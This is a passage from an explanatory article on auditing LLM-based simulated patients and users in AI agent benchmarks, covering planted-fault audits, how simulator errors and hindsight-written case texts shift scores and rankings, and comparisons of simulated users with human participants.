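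The suite also had several chances to catch each fault, since one successful measure was enough, and it caught some faults only narrowly. None of its population measures detected users who stopped early. Stopping early improved the scores because the ordinary simulator talked for longer than real users, so shorter sessions looked more realistic. The suite was credited with catching this fault because of a different measure, which favoured the control in only 56% of pairs, compared with 71% for SWE-Together's best measure.

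Faults were even harder to detect when only some of the replays had them. When half the replays in a set approved broken work, the suite's population measures did no better than chance at telling the set from a sound one. The suite also could not reliably screen individual conversations. With a cut-off that let through 5% of replays with faults in the goal, requirements, persona, language or role, its best measure kept only 10% of the controls. A suite that can show that one simulator is worse than another on average may be of little use for deciding which transcripts to discard.

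A single example, which the researchers selected, suggests that the new measures can find faults nobody planted. In one control replay, the simulated user was meant to start a YouTube channel about alternate history but chose internet mysteries instead. VISTA's goal score and SWE-Together's intent score were both perfect, but the new suite detected a major change of goal.

Human readers did badly on the same task of picking the faulty replay from each pair. They scored 56%, with half credit for "unsure", and 50% for users who stated every requirement at the start. They scored only 68% even when the user switched language. The two raters gave the same answer in just 10% of those language-switch pairs, so they may not have understood what counted as a fault. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on people to read transcripts without a record and a specific list of questions.

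### Three levels of fidelity

Zhou and colleagues measure a simulator at three levels. Ranking agreement is how closely the ranking of agents based on simulated users' reactions matches the ranking based on real users' reactions. Population fidelity is how closely simulated users match real users in overall patterns, such as message length, responses to errors and how much of the information comes from the user. Individual fidelity is whether each replay keeps the original person's goal, requirements and personality.

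They scored six simulators on 351 real sessions, with a maximum score of 100 at each level. The first, third and fourth rows show their own design running on different models.

| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Population fidelity | Individual fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
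| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator led at all three levels. The one that best preserved individual users came third at ranking agents, and the best at ranking agents was well behind on individual fidelity. Testers comparing systems therefore can't assume that the most lifelike simulator will rank them most accurately.

SimulatorArena's lead in ranking, however, is less certain than it looks. Its correlation with the real ranking implies that it correctly ordered 30 of the 36 pairs among the nine agents, compared with 26 for the Sonnet 5 simulator, and a different set of agents could change the gap. The same language model also labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its biases may have affected both rankings. Most testers will have no ranking from real users, so they can only check a simulator at the other two levels and with faults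 they plant themselves.

### A minimum audit

A test of questioning needs its own set of faults, chosen for the damage they would do to the score. Six seem essential, and the chest pain patient can illustrate them:

| Fault to plant | Example |
|---|---|
| Altered fact | He says the pain takes an hour to stop after he rests, instead of a few minutes. |
| Invented fact | He says his father died of a heart attack, which the record doesn't mention. |
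| Oversharing | He mentions the stairs when the system asks how he is feeling. |
| Withholding | He says "I don't know" when the system asks directly about exertion. |
| Early exit | He leaves as soon as the system says something reassuring. |
| Favouritism | He gives one tested system two facts per question and the others one. |

Reading can reveal the first five faults. To check for favouritism, the tester should ask the simulated patient the same scripted questions under each tested system's name and count the facts it reveals. Hiding the names from the simulator in the real test also helps, although the simulator may still recognise a system's writing style. Changes to the facts should be subtle, because a grader that detects a change of language may still miss a change from minutes to hours. Ideally, someone who didn't design the checks should plant the faults.

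The number of transcripts to read depends on how rare an error the tester needs to rule out. If a reader finds no errors in n randomly chosen conversations, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 9% for 32 conversations and 5% for 60. Sixty conversations, spread across the tested systems and personas, is a reasonable minimum.

The tester can then mix in 20 conversations for each of the five readable faults. If a grader catches all 20 examples of a fault, its true rate of catching that fault is probably above 86%. Two clinicians should read all 160 conversations without knowing which are faulty, which would take each of them about 27 hours at ten minutes per conversation. An automated grader should mark the same set before anyone relies on it for the rest.

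The published audit should include:

- the simulator's model version, instructions and case records, or a sample of the records if they are confidential
- the share of replies and of whole conversations with an error, broken down by property, persona and tested system
- the share of each planted fault that the humans and the automated grader caught, and how many sound conversations they wrongly flagged
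- raw agreement as well as kappa, with separate figures for the planted errors
- the variation between simulated patients, compared with real patients where suitable data exist
- the transcripts and labels, so that other people can look for faults the tester didn't plant

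## How errors in the simulator and the case change the results

An audit shows how often a simulator makes errors, but not how those errors affect the scores. A common error that raises every system's score may do little harm if the tester only wants to know which system is better. A rarer error can reverse the ranking if it affects one system more than another. Testers can tell these two kinds of error apart with simple arithmetic.

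### Facts that come out too easily or not at all

Take a set of cases that each depend on one key fact, such as the chest pain patient's trouble with stairs. Any system diagnoses 90% of these cases correctly when it has the fact and 40% when it doesn't. System A's questions draw out the fact in 80% of cases, and system B's in 40%. With a faithful simulator, the scores are:

A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

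B: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%

Now suppose the simulator volunteers the fact in half of the cases where the system didn't draw it out. A then has the fact in 90% of cases and B in 70%, so A scores 85% and B scores 75%. Both scores rise and the gap halves, because B had missed the fact more often and so gains more from the simulator's help. In general, if the simulator volunteers the fact in a share v of the missed cases:

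measured gap = (1 − v) × true gap

A still scores higher than B, but the difference is harder to detect. If each system gets its own random sample of cases, the tester needs about three times as many cases to tell 85% from 75% as to tell 80% from 60%. The simulator would also inflate scores for very poor questioning. A system that only ever said "Go on" would score 65%, more than B's true score.

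Withholding information can have the opposite effect. If real patients would mention the fact unprompted in half of the missed cases, the true scores are 85% and 75%. A simulator that never volunteers anything would lower them to 80% and 60%, doubling the gap between them. A strict disclosure rule can therefore exaggerate how much good questioning matters, so it is not automatically the cautious choice.

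Withholding an answer to a direct question has a different effect. If the simulator wrongly says "I don't know" in a quarter of the cases where the system asks for the fact, A gets the fact in only 60% of cases and B in 30%. Their scores fall to 70% and 55%. The gap narrows to 15 points because A asks for the fact more often and so is denied it more often.

Some benchmarks protect part of the score from simulated patients that volunteer information. Each case in *KlinikeBench* has a list of topics, with a median of four, that the tested system must ask about. A judge model counts a topic only if the system explicitly raises it, so volunteered information earns no credit for questioning, though it can still help the system reach the right diagnosis. A system also loses the mark if it sensibly doesn't ask about something the patient has just mentioned, and it must raise every topic to pass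 the case. Volunteering could therefore raise diagnostic accuracy and lower the pass rate in the same test. Leaving volunteered topics out of the count would remove that penalty.

### Wrong answers

In the earlier example with two conditions, 30 of 100 patients had a heart problem and 70 had a strained muscle. One yes/no question raised accuracy from 70% to 90%. If the simulator reverses 20% of the answers at random, the system is right when an answer pointing to the correct condition is left unchanged (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or when an answer pointing to the wrong condition is reversed (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). Accuracy after asking is therefore 74%.

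The question now gains 4 points instead of 20, or 2 instead of 18 after the deduction for the user's time. Even if an audit found 80% of answers correct, the question would have lost four fifths of its benefit before that deduction. If the simulator reversed 25% of the answers, the benefit would disappear, and above 25%, a system that trusted the answers would do worse than one that never asked.

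Real simulators probably err more in one direction than the other. One that denies any symptom missing from its record produces false noes, while an agreeable one may produce false yeses. In the same example:

| Error | Accuracy | Main harm among 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of yeses become noes | 86% | The system misses about 5 more heart problems. |
| 20% of noes become yeses | 78% | The system treats about 13 more strained muscles as heart problems. |

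Plain accuracy falls three times as far with the false yeses, but a doctor would probably worry more about the false noes. A score that penalises missed heart problems more heavily may therefore change which simulator looks worse.

### Patients who all answer alike

A simulator can also give believable answers that vary too little. In the example, one in ten heart patients says no to the question and one in ten muscle patients says yes. The question would seem to be worth 30 points rather than 20 if every simulated patient gave the textbook answer for their condition, and nothing if they all said yes.

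*The Average Patient*, which found that simulated depressed patients vary much less than real ones, also measured how this affects the score of an interviewing system. One model interviewed each patient and another rated the symptoms. When the simulated patients had real people's symptom profiles, 18.8% of the first eight questionnaire symptoms were absent across all patients, and the system correctly identified whether a symptom was present in 96% to 98% of cases. A system that ignored the patient and reported every symptom as present would have been correct in about 81% of cases.

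When the simulated patients weren't based on real profiles, nearly all of the most severely depressed ones had every one of these symptoms, so the test could barely distinguish a careful interview from no interview.

The effect on severity ratings was the opposite. When the simulator received only a severity level, the system placed 20% to 26% of patients in the intended band, compared with 42% to 61% of patients with real profiles. It rated nearly all patients who were meant to be mildly to moderately severely depressed above their intended level. A tester who saw only the score would probably blame the interviewing system, although the simulator may have exaggerated the patients' symptoms. The simulator may also have treated a word such as "moderate" as a clinical diagnosis instead of a band on the questionnaire. If so, the label was a poor standard for judging the system's ratings.

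### Errors that favour one system

An error that is equally likely with every system, as in the calculations for A and B, can shrink or widen the gap, but A stays ahead. The order can change if the error is more likely with one system than the other. For example, if the simulator volunteers the fact only to B, and does so in more than two thirds of the cases B missed, B scores higher than A.

The choice of simulated patients can make either system in a comparison look better, even if the tester doesn't intend it, because systems differ in what they can do with the same patient. In *MoBayes*, a program calculates the probability of each disease and chooses the next question, while a language model only words the question and interprets the reply. The program can't use a volunteered fact that falls outside the question it asked, whereas an ordinary chatbot reads the whole conversation, so a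 patient who volunteers useful facts should help the chatbot more. Difficult patients favored MoBayes, whose score hardly changed when the patient was distrustful, dazed, verbose or overanxious, while GPT-5.4 working alone did much worse.

A system may also do better with a simulator from its own developers. *MoBayes* compared several systems on DDXPlus cases with two different simulators, using the same language model for each:

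| System | Correct with PatientSim | Correct with MEDDxAgent's simulator |
|---|---|---|
| MoBayes | 82% | 81% |
| Bayesian-CoT, a prompting method | 60% | 41% |
| MEDDxAgent | 45% | 56% |

When tested with PatientSim, MEDDxAgent scored 15 points below Bayesian-CoT, but it scored 15 points above it with the simulator MEDDxAgent's own developers had published. Each figure comes from 100 cases, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. But the two simulators used different sets of cases, which may explain some of it.

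The risk is greater for a system trained on conversations with a simulator, because it may have learned patterns particular to that simulator. That is a reason to retest it with people, as *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) did with psychiatrists playing the patients.

### Case text written with hindsight

A simulator that follows the case record perfectly can still give misleading results if the record itself is flawed. Many medical cases come from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis, so they include the details that turned out to matter. A system that reads such a summary in a test gets a selection of details that nobody could have made when the patient arrived.

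Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured this effect with an audit they call HindAudit. They used 27,489 emergency admissions from one US medical centre, covering 50 common groups of diagnoses. The audit examines three ways for hindsight to enter a test:

- The simulator's instructions include the final diagnosis.
- The simulator sees the rest of a record that doctors wrote afterwards.
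- The tested system itself reads a case description that someone wrote afterwards.

#### What the simulator knows

Benchmark developers usually worry most that a simulator will leak the diagnosis given in its instructions. The researchers tested for this using laboratory results, which a simulator invents when the tested system orders a test that the hospital never ran. They trained statistical models to predict the diagnosis from real results, then applied them to simulated ones. If a simulator leaked the diagnosis, the predictions should have been more accurate when its instructions included the diagnosis. Across five simulators, the largest increase in accuracy was 1.4 percentage points. Access to the rest of the record had a small but consistent effect on the simulated results.

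The simulated results were less informative than real ones. General-purpose models instructed to act as gatekeepers kept 16% to 62% of the diagnostic signal in the real results, depending on the simulator and the statistical model. Models trained on hospital data kept 70% to 84%.

Even so, a gatekeeper that sees the whole file may still make cases easier to diagnose. In a later analysis of 175 cases that laboratory tests would usually settle, one agent listed the correct diagnosis among its top five 8 percentage points more often with such a gatekeeper than with the real results. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gatekeeper made patients more typical. When a real result was unexpectedly normal for the disease, the gatekeeper replaced it with the usual abnormal one 61% of the time, compared with 39% when it knew only the patient's sex and main complaint. These replacements could supply the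 few decisive values an agent looks for, even if the results as a whole carry less information. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The audit also covers only laboratory results, and a simulator has more room to hint at the answer in a written scan report.

#### What the tested system reads

The case description had a much larger effect. Four language models diagnosed the same 1,053 patients from different texts, without asking anything:

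| Text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Information from arrival: the emergency department's triage record, past illnesses, allergies and family history | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

A language model wrote the benchmark-style summaries by following an existing benchmark's published instructions, and a filter then removed any summary that stated the diagnosis. In a larger set, nearly half of the summaries that passed the filter still contained a word from the diagnosis. These words don't explain the summaries' advantage over the arrival information, which was 14.2 points before the researchers deleted them from every text and 14.8 points after. Many of the remaining clues were symptoms that pointed to the diagnosis, such as black stools in a patient with internal bleeding.

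Writing style doesn't explain much of the advantage either, because rewriting the arrival information as a similar narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,091 other patients from the same hospital data, using a rule for success set in advance. The advantage was 11.1 points for the summaries and 18.1 for the discharge histories. A differently worded prompt reduced the summaries' advantage to 10 points, so its size is less certain than its direction.

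#### Scores, rankings and the value of tests

Six interactive agents also did better with the hindsight text. They could order up to eight examinations and received the real results. Their average accuracy was 30.7% when they started from the arrival information, 37.9% from the summaries and 43.2% from the discharge histories. Only two agents, which were of similar strength, swapped places in the ranking between the arrival information and the summaries. The summaries would therefore have worked almost as well for choosing the best agent, but they would have overstated how often it would be right with a newly arrived patient.

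The published figures also suggest that hindsight can hide the value of gathering information. Four of the six agents used the same models as the first experiment. Starting from the arrival information, those models averaged 25.4% without examinations and 30.8% with them. Starting from the summaries, they averaged 39.7% without and 38.3% with. The prompts differed between the two experiments, so the exact changes are unreliable, but the examinations seem to have helped only when the opening text hadn't already included much of what they could reveal.

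#### Why the gap is an upper bound

The 14.2-point gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, which may be much smaller. The hospital database has no notes from the doctor who first saw the patient, so the arrival information lacks the story a patient would normally tell. Zhu and colleagues give an invented example of a 68-year-old woman whose recorded complaint is weakness. The later summary mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen, which point to bleeding in the gut. A reader of the summary can't tell whether she told the first doctor this or someone picked out these details later because they fitted the diagnosis.

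In a test of questioning, how much this distinction matters depends on where the text appears. Mentioning the black stools in the opening message weakens the test either way, because the tested system no longer has to ask about them. Including them in the simulated patient's private record is legitimate if a doctor could have learned of them by asking. The record is then unfair only if it omits the irrelevant complaints and false leads that a real patient would also have mentioned.

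### What happens when the simulator changes

Testers can check directly how the simulator affects the results by rerunning the test with a different simulator and keeping everything else fixed. The published results of such swaps seem to conflict.

*MedRoundsQA* kept GPT-4o as the doctor on 100 cases and changed only the model playing the patient. Diagnostic accuracy was 30% with DeepSeek-Chat, 31% with GPT-4o and 29% with Claude. The similar scores are reassuring, but a comparison on 100 cases can miss quite large effects. If 20 of the cases had a different result under two simulators, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 9 points either way. Because only one model played the doctor, the comparison also couldn't show whether changing the simulator would change the ranking of doctor models.

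*KlinikeBench* tested eight models with four patient models and found that the ranking was relatively stable. This is better evidence about rankings, but the comparison used only 50 tasks, so each task was worth 2 points. Several of the eight models were within about 2 points of each other on the full benchmark, so their order on 50 tasks would depend partly on luck even if the patient model stayed the same.

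In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied outpatient referral, the task of sending each patient to the right hospital department. They used 860 patient records and two hospitals, with 45 and 25 departments. The system named a department at the start and again after each of five rounds of questions. They found that the overall ranking and trends stayed broadly the same when DeepSeek-Chat replaced GPT-4o as the simulated patient.

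Their figures show more movement than that description suggests. The two hospitals' results appear to be the wrong way round in the DeepSeek data, since most models score higher there with 45 departments than with 25, the opposite of the pattern with GPT-4o. But some changes are large whichever way the columns go. For the hospital with 45 departments:

| Measure | GPT-4o as patient | DeepSeek as patient, columns switched | DeepSeek as patient, columns as published |
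|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's accuracy before any questions | 50.2% | 59.1% | 67.2% |
| Gemma's final accuracy | 41.0% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o's final accuracy | 67.9% | 69.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o's gain from five rounds | 5.5 points | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |

Among the eight models in both sets of results, Gemma rises from seventh place to fourth under either reading. Much of its improvement was present before it asked any questions. The patient's instructions contain the complaint and medical history but no rule for disclosing them, so one simulator may have included more in its opening message than the other.

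GPT-4o stays in first place, and its final accuracy hardly changes if the columns need switching. But whether or not they do, its gain from asking questions falls by more than half. That gain is the main result in a test of questioning, and a reader who compares only final scores could miss the change.

Zhu and colleagues cite a fourth study, PULSE-CARE, by Dutta, Mishra and colleagues (2026), which found that agents' scores change substantially when the simulated patient changes. They take this to mean that a score holds only for the simulator that produced it. They don't report how large the changes were or whether the ranking changed too. The finding is compatible with a stable ranking in *KlinikeBench*, because all the scores can change while their order stays the same. It conflicts more directly with the small differences in *MedRoundsQA*, probably in part because the tests were designed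 differently.

### Which designs make scores sensitive

The example with systems A and B gives a simple rule for one key fact:

change in score = change in the share of cases where the system has the fact × the benefit of having it

The fact was worth 50 points there, so a simulator that revealed it in an additional 10% of cases would raise the score by 5 points. If the fact were worth only 5 points, the same fault would add half a point. A score can therefore be stable across simulators either because they behave alike or because their answers hardly affect it.

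The second explanation seems to apply to some of *MedRoundsQA*. GPT-4o, the only doctor in the swap, obtained just 10% of the available record fields in the main test and received the examination findings without asking, so the simulators had few chances to change its diagnosis. A doctor that asked more and used the answers well might have been more sensitive to the choice of patient simulator.

Scores also depend on how much freedom the simulator has. *MedRoundsQA* told every patient model to answer strictly from the same record, which left the models little room to differ. Changing the persona, which also changed how much the patient said, moved accuracy by 7 to 8 points, far more than changing the model did. The patients in the referral study had looser instructions, and some systems' scores moved by more than 10 points. The tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits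 the arithmetic. Scores should be most sensitive to the simulator when the opening message reveals little, the answers matter a lot and the rules let each simulator decide what to disclose.

The first two of those conditions are desirable in a test of questioning, because without them the questions can't make much difference. The tester should therefore reduce the simulator's freedom, for example by fixing the opening message and labelling when the patient may reveal each fact.

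A useful comparison of simulator models should also include a more talkative and a more reticent patient, and at least two tested systems that question in different ways. For each combination, the tester should report the score without questions, the gain from asking them, and the share of key facts the patient volunteered. If the final scores agree but the gains don't, the choice of simulator has changed the result the test was meant to measure.

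## Simulated users compared with members of the public

Rerunning a test with a second simulator can't reveal an error that both simulators share. If every language model used as a simulated user gives the tested system more help than a person would, their scores can match and still be too high. Three studies from 2026 checked for shared errors by giving people the same tasks and AI systems as the simulated users. The people in these studies acted out written cases, while in two other 2026 studies an AI system questioned real patients.

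### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten short scenarios that described them as the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants' answers about conditions counted as correct if they named at least one from the list.

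The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and later ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the participant. They gave this simulated user the whole scenario and told it to use everyday language, invent no symptoms and act as if it had no medical knowledge.

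| Who gave the final answer | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated user, after talking to the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A participant, after talking to the model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the participants with a chatbot, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

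The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now outdated, so these scores are a poor guide to how well people would do with a current chatbot. The gap between simulated users and people may last longer, although a newer model might simulate participants differently.

The models named relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in under 34.5%. On average, simulated users reproduced a little over half of this fall, but they didn't have trouble with the same scenarios as people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

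Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line across the ten scenarios for each model to see whether the simulated scores predicted the human ones. A slope of 1 would mean that human scores rose by 10 points for every 10-point rise in simulated scores, and a slope of 0 would mean that simulated scores did not predict human scores.

| Model | Slope for level of care (95% interval) | Slope for conditions (95% interval) |
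|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (0.08 to 0.58) | −0.01 (−0.35 to 0.33) |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 (0.00 to 0.62) | −0.17 (−0.46 to 0.12) |
| Command R+ | 0.20 (−0.18 to 0.58) | −0.01 (−0.52 to 0.50) |

The slopes for level of care make the simulator look somewhat worse than it was. When simulated scores jump between 0% and 100% and human scores vary less, the slope will be well below 1 even if both rank the scenarios identically. The published intervals imply correlations of roughly 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for level of care, so the simulated users gave some indication of which scenarios people would find hard on that measure, but they gave none for naming conditions.

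### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, compared with 94.9% when they had the whole scenario. Participants then included a relevant condition in under 34.5% of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the model made its suggestions, and by at least 34 more afterwards.

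To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but the other nine apparently never did. Some participants also behaved in ways a simulated patient would not if it only answered questions truthfully. Several mainly asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one seemed to hold back information to test the model's suggestions.

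The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. Elsewhere in the study, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants often failed to pick out the right condition even when a model suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than choosing at random from the model's suggestions.

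*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a tidy case description and what people say. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites an older study in which doctors' diagnoses after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. Better questions from the chatbots could have recovered much of the first loss in the UK experiment, but the larger loss came after the questioning. A benchmark that scores only the model's own diagnosis, as many tests with simulated patients do, would not detect this larger loss.

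### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a similar comparison for customer service using τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change records, and a program checks whether the final database is correct. The researchers had 451 people in the United States play the customer across all 165 tasks, with three people per task, and had 31 language models play the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

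They summarised how closely each simulator matched the people in a score called the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six parts, each out of 100:

| Part | What it compares | People | Best simulator overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
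| Clarification | Expressions of doubt or certainty, questions and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Task outcomes | The agent's success rate on easier and harder tasks | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six parts | 92.7 | 76.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator. People score below 100 because their score comes from comparing three groups of people with one another, and those groups also differed.

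The first four parts come from counts, such as the share of messages that contain "please", "thanks" or "sorry". For each count, the score is:

match = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of the two values)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. The match is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Each of the four parts is the average match across several counts.

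The ratings part is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's, as a percentage of the scale. For task outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people in each band. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more tasks, and subtracted the result from 100.

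The overall index isn't ideal for choosing a simulator to test how well an AI system asks questions. Oversharing damages such a test more than excessive politeness does, but communication style accounts for 42% of the gap between DeepSeek and people, and information pattern and clarification together account for only 25%. GPT-5-mini had the best clarification score of any simulator, 83.1, but an overall index of only 71.5. The behavioural parts of the index also compare averages across conversations, which may be why they detected none of the faults that other researchers planted in simulators.

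### How simulated customers behave

The simulated customers tended to give more information at the start. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages, while people used 32% of theirs. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three messages, while the person took eight, partly because the agent first failed to find the person's account.

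Simulated customers also cooperated more easily when the agent made a mistake. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human customer replied "No" and then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same role, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had looked up. A tester who used only GPT-4o would not learn how the agent handles a blunt correction.

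The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern. The evidence on reactions to errors is weaker than the rest because their program searched every message for words such as "frustrated" or "instead" without checking that the agent had just made a mistake. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%, but some of those changes may have been unrelated to an error.

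*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found the same habits when users asked for help with travel, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. Simulated users' messages averaged 178 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 37 for the 146 human participants. The simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for people, and promised to follow the advice in 96%, compared with 14%. The two groups had different sets of tasks and partly different assistants, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

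These habits seem to make the agent's job easier. In the τ-bench study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people, but lower with the four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these four models following instructions poorly rather than to realism.

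A more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, both well below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to act more like people by revealing information gradually, expressing uncertainty and showing frustration after errors, its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The researchers tested one such prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might still work.

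### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also used τ-bench, but only its shopping tasks. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and first changed only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 tasks, this changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The rates with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking as the customer were in between.

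To compare simulated users with people, the researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so that the average simulated success rate was 50%. They gave these tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups.

With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, only about five points below the simulated result. But the gap was larger on some groups of tasks, in both directions. On tasks that had always failed with the simulator, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

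Some of the first error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task can fail five times in a row through bad luck, and it will then tend to do better when anyone tries it again. If the true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks that had failed all five times would succeed about 14% of the time in further runs with the same simulator, which would explain nearly half of the 30.8%. Under the same assumption, tasks that had succeeded three times out of five would succeed 57% of the time, so the simulator still appears to overestimate people's success rate, which was 39.0%. With only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could considerably change either the 30.8% or the 39.0%.

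The researchers summarised the mismatch as a calibration error, the average difference between simulated and human success rates across the six levels of difficulty:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
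| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

A simulator can match the average success rate and still be wrong at individual levels. In the first row, the agent's success rate with speakers of Standard American English was almost exactly the simulated 50%, but only because errors of nearly 12 points at the different levels cancelled out. Under the assumption about task difficulty above, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of about 9 points, so the differences between groups are more informative than the size of the errors.

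The difference between the two American groups was large and statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The way they chose the tasks can't explain it, since they compared both groups with the same simulated runs. But everyone in the first group was White and everyone in the second was Black, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from dialect itself. The differences in the agent's success rate between countries could be due to chance.

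Prompt changes meant to improve the simulator made it more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. Telling it to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city improved the match for India by 7.9 points but worsened it for Kenya by 8.6 points.

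### Do simulated users make tasks easier?

Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as an "easy mode" for agents, while Seshadri and colleagues found that a simulator made the hardest tasks look harder than they were with people. Simulated users may exaggerate the differences between tasks, which would explain both findings. A simulator that behaves almost the same way every time tends to either always succeed or always fail on a given task, as the simulated users did in most of the medical scenarios.

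The gap between average success rates with simulated users and with people can depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose people succeed on 70% of attempts at an easy task and 30% at a hard one, and a simulator turns these rates into 100% and 0%. In a test with three easy tasks for every hard one, people would average 60% and the simulator 75%. With equal numbers of each, both would average 50%. Similarly, the gap was as large as 14 points on τ-bench, where most tasks are fairly easy for current agents, but about 5 points with American participants when Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level.

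The customer's behaviour probably matters too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers, and the agent alone in 24.5% and 48.9% respectively. A simulator that follows its instructions closely removes many of the failures that people cause, which would raise the average even if the tasks varied just as much from run to run.

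The two studies also differ in ways that make their averages hard to compare. They used different agents, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the human conversations in which an automated grader judged that the person had played the role well. This probably removed some failures and made the gap look smaller. Their success rates also depend on τ-bench's check of the database, but participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check were successful.

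### Broad comparisons and scripted participants

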